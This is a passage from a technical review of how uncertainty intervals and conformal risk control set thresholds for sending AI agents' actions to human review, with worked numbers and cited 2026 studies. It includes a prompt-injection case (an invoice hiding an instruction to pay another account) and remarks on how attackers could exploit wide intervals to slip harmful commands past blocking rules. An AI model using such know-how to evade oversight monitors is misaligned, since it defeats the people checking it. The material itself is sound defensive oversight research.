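Suppose that the uncertainty about an action's risk is roughly normal, with standard deviation σ. The upper end of a one-sided interval is then U = s + kσ, where k is 1.28 at the 90% level, 1.645 at 95% and 2.33 at 99%. The upper-bound rule reviews an action when

s + kσ ≥ τ, or s ≥ τ − kσ.

The rule therefore works like comparing the risk score alone to a threshold that falls as the uncertainty grows. At the 95% level, the effective threshold is 0.167 when σ = 0.02 and 0.101 when σ = 0.06.

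The number of extra reviews depends on how many scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the scores follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 0.10 and more scores near 0 than anywhere else. The share of scores at or above x is (1 − x)⁹, so the point rule reviews 0.8⁹, or 13%, of all actions. The upper-bound rule reviews these shares:

| σ | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
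|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.06 | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 51% | 72% | 100% |

At the 95% level, the effective threshold reaches zero when σ is about 0.12, and the rule then reviews everything.

If σ is the same for every action, the upper-bound rule only lowers the threshold, as with constant-width conformal intervals. If σ varies, the rule also changes which cases are reviewed. Suppose half the actions are familiar, with σ = 0.02, and half are unfamiliar, with σ = 0.06, and both halves have the same distribution of scores. Under the point rule, each half gets half the reviews. Under the upper-bound rule at the 95% level, the overseer reviews 19% of the familiar actions and 38% of the unfamiliar ones, so two-thirds of the reviews go to unfamiliar actions. A familiar action with a score of 0.12 has an upper end of 0.15 and is cleared, while an unfamiliar action with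 the same score has an upper end of 0.22 and goes to a reviewer.

### Equal coverage with unequal review loads

Intervals with the same 90% coverage can send different numbers of cases to human review. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) tests the overlap rule on engineering designs. A fast neural network predicts a quantity such as drag, and a slow simulation, which takes the place of the human reviewer, runs only if the network's interval contains the design limit. If an interval contains the true value and lies entirely on one side of the limit, the decision must be right. With 90% coverage, at most 10% of all designs can therefore get a wrong decision without a simulation.

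On CircuitNet, a dataset about congestion in computer chips, constant-width conformal intervals sent 46.4% of designs to simulation, conformalised quantile regression sent 65.9%, and Tan and colleagues' method sent 11.6%. Their method trains intervals to be especially narrow when the prediction is close to the limit, because even a fairly narrow interval there will contain the limit, while a much wider one further away may not. For all three methods, wrong decisions made without a simulation stayed below 0.5%.

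Much of the reduction probably came from better predictions, since the average error fell from 0.0082 with constant-width intervals to 0.0024. A version with equally accurate predictions but no special treatment of the threshold sent 15.3% of cases to simulation, so the threshold-aware widths account for the further drop to 11.6%.

Tan and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee doesn't require interval widths to measure uncertainty. Training shrinks intervals near the threshold because wide ones there cause reviews, so an overseer can no longer take a narrow interval as a sign of good evidence. The guarantee is also an average over all cases and could fail for those closest to the threshold.

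Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found similar variation with yes/no outcomes. They used 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud and equipment failure, and a three-way rule that clears a case if its prediction set is {0}, blocks it if the set is {1}, and otherwise asks a person. All the methods had a 90% target:

| Method | Cases sent to a person | Rare cases whose set contains the true label |
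|---|---|---|
| One conformal cut-off for all cases | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| Separate cut-offs for rare and common outcomes | 38.3% | 92.2% |
| Separate cut-offs with cost-based review | 71.9% | 97.7% |

The light workload in the top row comes from clearing most of the frauds and failures.

### The price of caution

In the cost model, reviewing an action with a mean risk of 0.12 costs 20 units and averts an expected loss of 12, so caution adds 8 units to the expected cost. The next table adds this up over 1,000 actions with Beta(1, 9) scores, treating each score as the mean risk and using the 95% level. About 100 of the actions are harmful.

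| Rule | Reviews | Harms caught | Added cost compared with the point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 134 | 38 | none |
| Upper-bound, σ = 0.02 | 193 | 48 | 100 |
| Upper-bound, σ = 0.06 | 382 | 73 | 1,410 |

Tripling σ multiplies the added cost by about 14, because it adds more reviews and the extra cases have lower risks.

Singh and colleagues' results show the same diminishing returns. They calculate a break-even price for a review by dividing the savings from fewer errors by the share of cases reviewed. On a scale where a missed rare case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the average cost of errors was 0.340 with a fully automatic threshold, 0.143 with separate cut-offs and 0.021 with cost-based review. Cost-based review sends 71.9% of cases to review, so the 0.021 must exclude nearly all the cost of those reviews. On these averages, the reviews made with separate cut-offs are worthwhile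 at up to 0.51 units each, but the additional reviews made with the cost-based method are worthwhile only at up to 0.36.

An overseer may still have good reasons to review a case. The review can produce a useful label, a promised miss rate may require it, or losses may grow faster than the number of harms.

Another possible reason is that the overseer refuses to average over the risks that the interval allows. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes decisions of this kind, which start from a set of plausible probabilities instead of one. The overseer calculates each option's expected loss at the least favourable risk in the interval and picks the option with the lowest result. Clearing has a worst-case expected loss of 100·U and a review always has a loss of 20, so the overseer reviews when U is above 0.20, which is the upper-bound rule. Decision theorists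 call this attitude ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, as distinct from a dislike of bad luck at known odds.

Ambiguity aversion is easiest to defend when the interval is all the overseer has. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. A risk interval alone has the same limitation, so the overseer can't calculate a mean from it without further assumptions. With a full posterior, the overseer can calculate the mean, and using only the upper end of the interval would ignore most of the available information.

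### The risk-averse argument for prediction sets

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed argument for acting on the worst case in a set, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They accept that calibrated probabilities are the right information for anyone who wants the best average result. Their decision-maker instead wants a guarantee that utility will reach some minimum with probability at least 1 − α. This minimum can differ from case to case, and the aim is to make it as high as possible on average. In finance, this measure is called value at risk.

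If the decision-maker knows only a prediction set with coverage of 1 − α, the best policy is provably to choose the option whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Using a set instead of the full probabilities needn't make decisions worse, because this rule, applied to a suitably designed set, provably matches the best policy available with full knowledge of the probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds that any set with valid coverage gives a valid guarantee, though the guarantee is weaker if the set is badly designed.

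The main experiment used chest X-rays. If a patient is healthy, taking no action has a utility of 10 and ordering further tests has a utility of 4. If the patient has COVID-19, the utilities are 0 and 8. When the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst case is 0 for no action and 4 for tests, so the rule selects tests. Someone who maximises average utility and has only these two options would order tests only if the chance of COVID-19 exceeded 43%.

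In the experiment, the rule that maximised average utility took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse rule reduced this share to below 10% at α = 0.02 and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, with α = 0.05, the risk-averse rule recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2, but lowered average utility by 15%.

The X-ray result is less decisive than it looks, because anyone who finds the 60% unacceptable could reasonably conclude that the utilities were wrong. If ignoring a COVID-19 patient had a utility of −40 instead of 0, maximizing average utility would mean ordering a test whenever the chance of COVID-19 exceeded 11%. The overseer can often get the same caution by stating the losses more accurately.

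The argument also gives only limited support to upper-bound rules on the probability of harm. If an action's mean risk is at most α, an overseer can clear it and guarantee no harm with probability 1 − α. Above α, only a review can guarantee a loss below 100 with that probability. With α = 0.05, the overseer therefore reviews every action with a mean risk above 0.05, whether the loss from a review is 2 units or 90. This is a point rule with a lower threshold, so the width of the interval around the risk doesn't affect which actions are reviewed.

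*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) studies a more conservative objective, the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. If an action has a risk of 0.01, harm makes up a fifth of its worst 5% of outcomes, which gives an average loss of 20. The threshold is therefore 0.01. The table compares these objectives for a single action:

| Objective | Review when |
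|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | mean risk is above 0.20 |
| Lowest loss limit that holds with 95% probability | mean risk is above 0.05 |
| Lowest average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes | mean risk is above 0.01 |
| Lowest expected loss at the worst risk in the interval | upper end is above 0.20 |

Only ambiguity aversion, in the last row, depends on the interval's width. For graded severity, however, the argument by Kiyani and colleagues leads to an upper-bound rule. If the loss rises with severity, the worst outcome in a prediction interval is its upper end, and the overseer reviews the action when the loss at that end exceeds the loss from a review.

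Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this approach ignores outcomes outside the set, however terrible they are. For an option whose worst loss is ℓ_in inside the set and ℓ_out outside it, they show that the worst-case expected loss is

ℓ_in + α·max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0).

Suppose the set contains only "no harm" and α = 0.05. Clearing the action has a worst-case expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the cost of a review. If a missed harm costs 1,000 instead of 100, the worst-case expected loss is 50 and the overseer should review the action, but a rule based only on the outcomes in the set would still clear it. The objection therefore matters most for rare, severe harms. The formula assumes coverage holds for each individual case. No useful method can guarantee this in general, so Wang and Dobriban's practical algorithm relies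 on average coverage.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, point out a different weakness, which is that the original guarantee only holds on average over all decisions. If an overseer reviews 80% of actions and a review never breaks the guarantee, the whole 5% allowance can fall on the 20% that were cleared, and a quarter of those could be harmful. Zhu and colleagues require the guarantee to hold separately for each type of decision, which would limit the harmful share of cleared actions to 5%.

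### Uncertainty that reduces protection

Under a lower-bound rule, a wide interval delays a block. With a blocking threshold of 0.80, the rule blocks an action only when

s ≥ 0.80 + kσ.

At the 95% level, the rule blocks an action only if its score is above 0.83 when the score's uncertainty, σ, is 0.02, or above 0.90 when σ is 0.06. An action with a score of 0.85 is therefore blocked at the lower uncertainty but not at the higher one. When σ exceeds about 0.12, the rule blocks nothing.

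If an overseer blocks an action only when its whole risk interval is above the limit, a wide interval can leave a dangerous action unblocked. This does little damage if unblocked actions go to a reviewer. If they run instead, the dangerous actions with the most uncertain scores are the most likely to run, and an attacker could benefit from making a harmful command look unfamiliar. Anti-doping rules avoid a similar problem by fixing the margin added to the limit. ILAC explains that this margin depends on the largest uncertainty the rules accept and is the same for every laboratory, so a less precise laboratory doesn't get a higher limit.

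If every interval is wide, an upper-bound rule sends every case to review and no longer sorts them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report the same problem with a related safeguard in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their system predicts whether river water will be too warm for salmon. If a day looks unlike the training data, the system raises the estimated risk of a wrong prediction to at least 0.5. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, it applied this minimum to every day and sent them all to review.

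Reviewing everything can be the right decision. At the ten new stations, the model's predictions were wrong on 34% to 83% of days, and full review was the cheapest policy at eight of them, assuming a perfect reviewer. But the safeguard did not help in choosing which days to review first. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days that people reviewed, it did almost exactly as well as a simple rule based on the model's confidence.

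A badly chosen cut-off on a point score can have much the same effect. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that inspects industrial surfaces for defects and sends an image to human review whenever its confidence is below 0.90. In a test on 270 images, it sent 237 to review and caught both of the model's errors, or about 118 reviews per error.

### Ranking under a fixed review budget

If reviewers can handle only 50 actions a day and there are always more than 50 candidates, the width of the intervals changes only which actions they review, not how many.

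Yu and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected cost reviews the cases with the largest expected savings, up to the review limit, and leaves out any case where a review would cost more than it saves. If the reviewer catches every harm and all harms are equally serious, this policy ranks cases by mean risk.

Ranking by the upper end can give a different order. Suppose there is time for one more review. A familiar action has a mean risk of 0.25 with σ = 0.02, and an unfamiliar one has a mean risk of 0.12 with σ = 0.10:

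| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Upper end, 90% level | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Upper end, 99% level | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% moves the review from the familiar action to the unfamiliar one, which adds 25 − 12 = 13 units to the expected loss. In this example, the choice of confidence level determines how much known risk the overseer accepts in order to examine something uncertain.

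*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured how much the choice of ranking matters for software that outlines structures in medical images. With a review budget of 10%, selecting what to review by a single threshold on Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty reduced errors by 14.7%. A rule that combined the same uncertainty estimates with the model's confidence reduced errors by 38.6%. Also switching to a different uncertainty estimate increased the reduction to only 43.2%.

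More information about uncertainty doesn't always improve decisions. On the original river, Yu and colleagues compared the model's plain confidence with a risk estimate that also used the spread of an ensemble, a conformal set and the distance from the training data. The richer estimate ranked errors slightly better over all days (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect). But with no limit on reviews, it led to reviews on 44% of days instead of 31% and raised the average daily cost from 0.416 to 0.567. A missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, so days the model predicted to be safe were reviewed if their estimated risk was above 0.01. The 1,195 training cases were too few to estimate such small risks well.

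### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose the correct σ is 0.06 but the scorer reports 0.02. The true risk then falls below its "95%" upper limit only about 71% of the time. In the example with 1,000 actions, the upper-bound rule sends 193 actions to review instead of 382, and about 25 more harms get through. If the scorer instead reports 0.06 when the correct σ is 0.02, people carry out about 190 extra reviews, which cost 3,800 units but avert an expected loss of 2,500.

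Intervals that are too wide would be worse than intervals that are too narrow for an overseer who cares only about average loss, but intervals that are too narrow would be worse for an overseer who has promised a low miss rate.

Intervals that are too wide are easier to detect than ones that are too narrow, because they produce a long queue of mostly harmless cases. When intervals are too narrow, the system clears the affected actions without review, so the overseer gets no labels that would reveal the mistake unless someone checks a random sample of cleared actions. Extra reviews also cause a less visible problem, because tired reviewers start approving requests without reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that asks for more approvals can therefore be less safe.

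## Review thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate, and what breaks the guarantee

An upper-bound rule makes a router more cautious, but the overseer still doesn't know what share of harmful cases will get through. Conformal risk control lets the overseer set a limit on that share, called the miss rate. It uses labelled harmful cases to choose one review threshold that keeps the miss rate below the limit, rather than giving each case an interval. The guarantee holds for any scorer, but it requires the labelled cases and new cases to be exchangeable, and in AI oversight they often aren't.

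### Setting the threshold from known harmful cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of error. To limit the miss rate, the overseer collects n harmful cases that played no part in training the scorer. For each possible threshold, the overseer counts how many of them score below it, since the router would clear those. The right threshold is the highest one for which

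(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. With 199 harmful cases and a 5% limit, (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 0.05, so the threshold may miss at most 9. The overseer sorts the 199 scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest.

This limit follows from the same rank argument as split conformal prediction. The router misses the next harmful case only if that case's score is among the ten lowest of the 200 scores, including its own. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability is 10/200, or 5%.

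The "+ 1" counts the new case as a miss, which sets a minimum sample size. Even if a threshold misses none of the n harmful cases, it meets the limit only when 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so the overseer needs at least 19 harmful cases for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the overseer can meet the limit only by reviewing everything.

Finding these cases takes a lot of labelling. If 1% of actions are harmful, the overseer has to label about 20,000 random actions to find 199 harmful ones. Harmful examples written by testers are easier to get, but then the guarantee covers only harms that resemble those examples.

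The formula also puts no limit on the number of reviews. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and Beta(1, 9) scores, a threshold of 0.20 led to 134 reviews and caught 38% of the harm. A 5% miss rate would need a threshold of about 0.037, which would lead to 714 reviews. Only a better scorer could reduce the number of reviews without increasing the miss rate.

The general version of the method works for any loss with a known maximum B. If R(t) is the average loss on the calibration cases at threshold t, the condition becomes

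n/(n + 1) · R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

An overseer could count a missed catastrophe as 1 and a missed minor harm as 0.1, but the limit would then apply to the weighted average. If nine in ten harms were minor, the router could miss half of the minor ones and still have an average loss of only 0.045.

The loss must never fall when the threshold rises. Misses meet this condition because raising the threshold can never reduce the number of harmful cases cleared. If the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold rises, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the guarantee really depends on stability, meaning that leaving a case out of the calibration data must not increase the loss on that case by much. Stable methods can keep an approximate guarantee.

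### Control on average and control with high probability

Like conformal coverage, the 5% limit holds only on average over calibration sets. With any one set of 199 independent cases, the router's true miss rate has a 46% chance of being above 5%. With only 19 cases, the threshold is the lowest harmful score, and the true miss rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation with software that outlines polyps in medical images. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels the software could miss and calibrated it on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

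An overseer who has promised a regulator a 5% miss rate will probably want more than an even chance of keeping the promise. Allowing fewer misses in the calibration set improves the odds. If a threshold's true miss rate were 5%, it would miss four or fewer of 199 harmful cases only 2.7% of the time, and five or fewer 6.4% of the time. For 95% confidence, the threshold may therefore miss at most four of those cases, rather than nine.

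| | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sample, control on average | 19 | 99 |
| Smallest sample, 95% confidence | 59 | 299 |
| Misses allowed in 199, control on average | 9 | 1 |
| Misses allowed in 199, 95% confidence | 4 | sample too small |

### Three quantities with similar names

A promise to keep "risk below 5%" can refer to the miss rate, to the share of cleared cases that are harmful, or to the share of all cases that are both harmful and cleared. These can be very different for the same router:

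| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cleared actions | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and cleared | 60 | 250 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 5% |
| Harm among cleared cases | 0.7% | 25% |
| Cleared harms among all cases | 0.6% | 2.5% |

When harm is rare, a router can miss most of it and still meet a 1% limit on either of the other two quantities. If 1% of actions are harmful, for example, clearing every action gives 1% for both. When harm is common, a router with a low miss rate can still clear a set of actions in which too many are harmful for the set to be trusted.

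The share of all actions that are harmful and cleared equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of actions that are harmful. If 1% of actions are harmful, a 5% limit on the miss rate is equivalent to a 0.05% limit on this share, and conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 labelled actions for a limit that low. About 20 of those would be harmful, so the overseer saves no labelling by limiting this share instead of the miss rate.

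The rate of harm among cleared cases is harder to control because it can fall when the threshold rises. If one threshold clears 100 cases, 5 of them harmful, and a higher threshold clears 300, 6 of them harmful, the rate drops from 5% to 2%. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) controls this rate with high probability for language models that answer questions, where a wrong answer that the system accepts corresponds to a harmful case that is cleared. For each candidate threshold, COIN counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then computes an exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper confidence limit for the true error rate. If the system accepts 300 calibration answers, the 95% limit stays below 5% as long as at most 8 are wrong.

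COIN uses the most permissive threshold for which this limit, and the limit at every stricter threshold, is acceptable. Without the condition on stricter thresholds, an overseer who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes may choose one that passed by luck. But very strict thresholds accept too few answers to pass, so the search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration cases. That minimum is low, since even 20 cases without an error give an exact 95% limit of 14%.

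In the COIN experiments, test error rates stayed below their targets on average. On a set of common-sense questions with a 15% error limit, COIN accepted 85% of the correct answers from the model Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 49% for an earlier conformal method. Using only a tenth of the data for calibration lowered the test error rate from 14.2% to 13.1%, because a smaller sample gives a wider margin.

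The practical importance of this margin is less clear. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) uses the same kind of limit to decide which questions a cheap language model can answer in place of an expensive one. A failure is a question that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one gets right. In a test on school mathematics, failures were limited to 30% of the questions sent to the cheap model. The paper's threshold sent 37% of questions to the cheap model, with a failure rate of 28.0%. An ordinary threshold, tuned on a validation set without a margin, sent 60%, with a failure rate of 31.7%.

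This result, which Uddin and Bauer call the key finding, comes from a single split of the data. The ordinary threshold sent about 670 test questions to the cheap model, so the excess of 1.7 points is only about one standard error. Their own search also picks the most permissive threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. They checked that the failure rate fell almost steadily as the threshold became stricter, which makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't rule it out.

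### Guarantees for debating models

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to groups of AI models. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each gives a probability for every option. A common rule is to accept the answer once the models agree, but they can persuade each other to choose a wrong one. After debate, the models unanimously chose a wrong answer on 23.9% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed.

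Conformal Social Choice averages the three sets of probabilities and builds a prediction set that contains the right answer for at least 95% of questions, on average. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question. The system makes an unreviewed mistake only when the right answer is outside the set, so on average this happens on at most 5% of all questions. Because that limit applies to all questions, including those sent to a person, more than 5% of the answers the system acts on could be wrong.

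The main test used a benchmark of ten-option questions in eight subjects. After the last round, the models agreed on a wrong answer 586 times, and the method would have sent 81.9% of those cases to a person. It would still have acted on the other 106 or so wrong answers, about 2.5% of the 4,158 test questions. In the ICML 2026 conference version, Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the method also acted on 2 wrong answers that the agreement rule would not have accepted.

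The paper acknowledges two limits. Simple thresholds on the averaged probability caught about as many mistakes as the conformal method, which therefore adds a guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer but does not improve detection. The guarantee also holds only if the operator fixes the round in advance. An operator who instead stops at the first round that leaves a single answer gives a wrong answer up to four chances to be that answer. Among questions settled this way before the last round, accuracy was 90.0% to 96.8%, depending on the subject, but no theorem guarantees that accuracy.

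### A separate limit for each part of a tool call

Averages over whole actions can hide a dangerous failure in a single field. Suppose an agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. Most of the fields in the payment call are harmless. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as the target of an action, a credential, a command or ordinary content.

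An overall limit can hide a high failure rate in one role. If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α permits a failure rate of up to α/p in that role. Targets were about 12% of the fields in the paper's data, so a 1% overall limit permits failures in about 8% of target fields. On one benchmark, a router with a 10% overall limit had an overall failure rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

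A field's score is its similarity to untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. The usual formula then sets each role's threshold, with n as the number of calibration fields in that role. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials were too rare, with at most 22 in any calibration set, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands. The 1% limit therefore applies to the pool, not to credentials alone. Even the 91 credential fields from all six models could support a limit of only about 3% with 95% confidence.

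Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models under attack:

| | No defence | One fixed threshold | Separate threshold per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 39.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if the router rejects flagged calls | 35.1% | 27.2% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Harmless fields changed or blocked | 0% | 6.6% | 30.6% |

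The setting in the last column is safe but blocks much useful work. The runs were recordings, so the agents also could not try another approach after a block.

On eight new combinations of models and attacks, separate thresholds for each role, with a conformal correction, stayed within a 2% limit every time, whereas the single fixed threshold did so 61% of the time. Most of this gain came from separating the roles, since fixed thresholds for each role did equally well without the correction before recalibration. After the thresholds were recalibrated on the new data, the correction raised the share of conditions within the limit from 89% to 98%.

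The guarantee counts allowed failures among all fields of a role, including those nobody attacked. In these benchmarks, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. If only 1% were under attack in real use, a router could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues note that calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem. This limits the miss rate, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

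### Calibrating a whole run

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate complete agent runs instead of single fields. An agent's final answer can look fine although it rests on the wrong document or a faulty tool result. Their method gives each step a risk score S between 0 and 1 and combines the scores as

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with a risk score of 0.10 each give a run score of 0.27. If a run's score is above a calibrated threshold, the run goes to a person, or the agent searches again or declines to answer. Steps within a run may depend on one another, because only the runs need to be exchangeable.

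The method limits the share of all runs that fail and still go ahead, and the target was 8%. The most realistic test used a simple agent, with no language model, that retrieved passages from a public dataset and used a counting tool. In the second half of the test, retrieval became harder and tool tasks more common. A threshold calibrated on final answers alone let failures through in 35.5% of runs. Scoring the whole run with a fixed threshold reduced this to 22.9%. Only the full method, which also corrects for drift, met the target, at 5.5%.

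It did so by intervening in 86.4% of runs. The agent completed the other 13.6% on its own, and about 40% of those failed, which is 5.5% of all runs. An overseer who mistook the 5.5% for the failure rate of runs the agent completed on its own would trust those runs far too much.

### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails when agents, users or tools change after calibration. Rahman and colleagues state a general bound on the damage. The risk can rise above α by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If a new kind of harm replaces 10% of the harmful cases and the scorer rates all of it as safe, a 5% miss rate becomes

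0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

The bound gives 15%, but to use it the overseer needs to know how far the cases have moved, and the scores alone may not show this.

One correction is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current ones. ToolChain-CRC does this and reports an effective sample size, which falls when few old runs resemble the current ones. It also estimates a margin for the remaining drift. In one test after a shift, the median margin was 67.5%, more than eight times the 8% target, so the bound was useless. The measured risk was only 0.3%, but the method had intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene reasonably treat a large margin as a warning to collect new labels.

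Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let recent errors move the threshold. Their method keeps a working error level α_t, which it uses in place of α to set the next threshold, and updates it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size (they used 0.005). An overseer could apply this update to the stream of harmful cases, counting each miss as an error. With a 5% limit, each miss lowers the working level by 0.00475 and each catch raises it by 0.00025, so 19 catches cancel one miss. If misses become more frequent, the level falls and the router sends more cases to review, including every case once the level is below zero.

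This needs no exchangeability at all. Over T cases, the average error rate is provably within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

of the target, where α₁ is the starting level. With a 5% limit, that is 191/T, or 19 percentage points after 1,000 harmful cases. It takes about 19,000 to guarantee one percentage point, more than most overseers will ever see. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the threshold swing more. The guarantee also concerns only the long-run average, so a bad month can follow a good one without breaking it.

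Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where the true value becomes known every day. It kept coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly. In oversight, cleared actions often get no labels. If the overseer updates the working level using only harmful cases that reviewers found, every case counts as a catch, because the router sent all of them to review. The working level then rises after each case, and the router clears more and more actions.

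### When only reviewed cases have labels

Recalibrating on recent reviews has the same flaw. Suppose 100 of last month's 10,000 actions were harmful. The router sent the 1,000 actions that scored at least 0.20 to review, and reviewers found 60 harmful ones. The other 40 harmful actions scored below 0.20 and went through without review.

The overseer now resets the threshold for a 5% miss rate using the 60 known cases. The formula allows two misses, since (2 + 1)/61 is just under 0.05, so the new threshold is the third-lowest of the 60 scores, say 0.22. The calculated miss rate is under 5%, but this threshold would have missed 42 of the 100 harmful actions. The next recalibration will use only cases above 0.22, so it will raise the threshold again.

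The remedy is to review a random share of the cleared actions and to record the probability of review for each one. If the overseer checks each of the 9,000 cleared actions with probability 0.10, reviewers will do about 900 extra reviews and find about 4 of the 40 missed harms. Each of these stands for ten, because nine others like it went unchecked. The estimated number of harmful actions is then

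60 + 4 × 10 = 100,

and the estimated miss rate is 40%. In general, each audited case has a weight of 1 divided by its probability of review. The overseer can audit some cleared actions more heavily, such as those just below the threshold, as long as every action has some chance of review. An action that reviewers can never see has no weight that would make up for its absence.

Such audits can detect a 40% miss rate much more easily than they can confirm a 5% one. If only 5 of the 100 harmful actions had gone through, a 10% audit would find none of them 59% of the time. If it found one, the estimated number of misses would be 10. To show that the rate is below 5%, the overseer has to pool audits over many months or check a larger share.

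*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds these weights into adaptive conformal methods. It shows that the standard versions can keep the right average coverage and still fail systematically on the outcomes of actions the system rarely chooses. A second version of the paper's method also predicts the missing outcomes. Its remaining bias is proportional to the error in these predictions times the error in the review probabilities, so the bias is small if either set of estimates is accurate.

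### Random requests for support

Kiyani and colleagues combine random checks with a moving threshold in their system for agents that ask for support. The agent always asks when the score reaches the threshold λ, and asks with a small probability μ when it doesn't. In oversight, support would be a human review that can prevent harm. The threshold moves only after a request shows that support helped:

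- if the score was at or above the threshold, λ rises by η·α;
- if the score was below it, λ falls by (η/μ)·(1 − μ − α).

Here η is the step size and α is the limit on missed support. With η = 0.001 and both μ and α at 0.10, λ rises by 0.0001 in the first case and falls by 0.008 in the second. A discovery below the threshold moves λ 80 times as far because it represents others that nobody checked. This weighting prevents the upward drift that occurs when labels come only from cases above the threshold.

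The guarantee needs no assumption about the cases, because its only source of randomness is the system's choice of which low-scoring cases to check, so it still holds under drift. But it is weak for small samples. With η = 0.001, μ = 0.10 and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the missed-support rate to exceed its limit by about 7 percentage points after 100,000 cases in which support would have helped. After 1,000 such cases, it guarantees nothing, because the allowed excess is more than 100 points.

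The measured results were much better than the theorem guarantees. Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. The missed-support rate converged to its target in all four tasks. They set each target to the model's missed-support rate when it decided for itself whether to ask for support. At that rate, using a score learned from the task text led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of task and model. Thresholding the model's stated confidence was unreliable, and sometimes led to many more requests than the model's own decisions.

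### Using each label twice

Human labels are scarce, and ordinary calibration requires holding some out of training. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses every label for both training and calibration. Its system divides the labels into groups and trains several copies of a correction model, each on all but one group. It then calibrates each copy on the group it was not trained on. The correction model learns where the AI's judgements tend to differ from people's, and applies what a reviewer says about one case to similar cases.

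Two rules send cases to a person. A safety rule escalates cases in which the corrected AI is not confident enough, and a learning rule picks informative cases at random with known probabilities. Because the rules are separate, the system can calculate how likely each label was to enter the data and weight the label accordingly. Labels from the learning rule update the model immediately. Labels from the safety rule decide the current case, but the system learns from them only at its next full recalibration.

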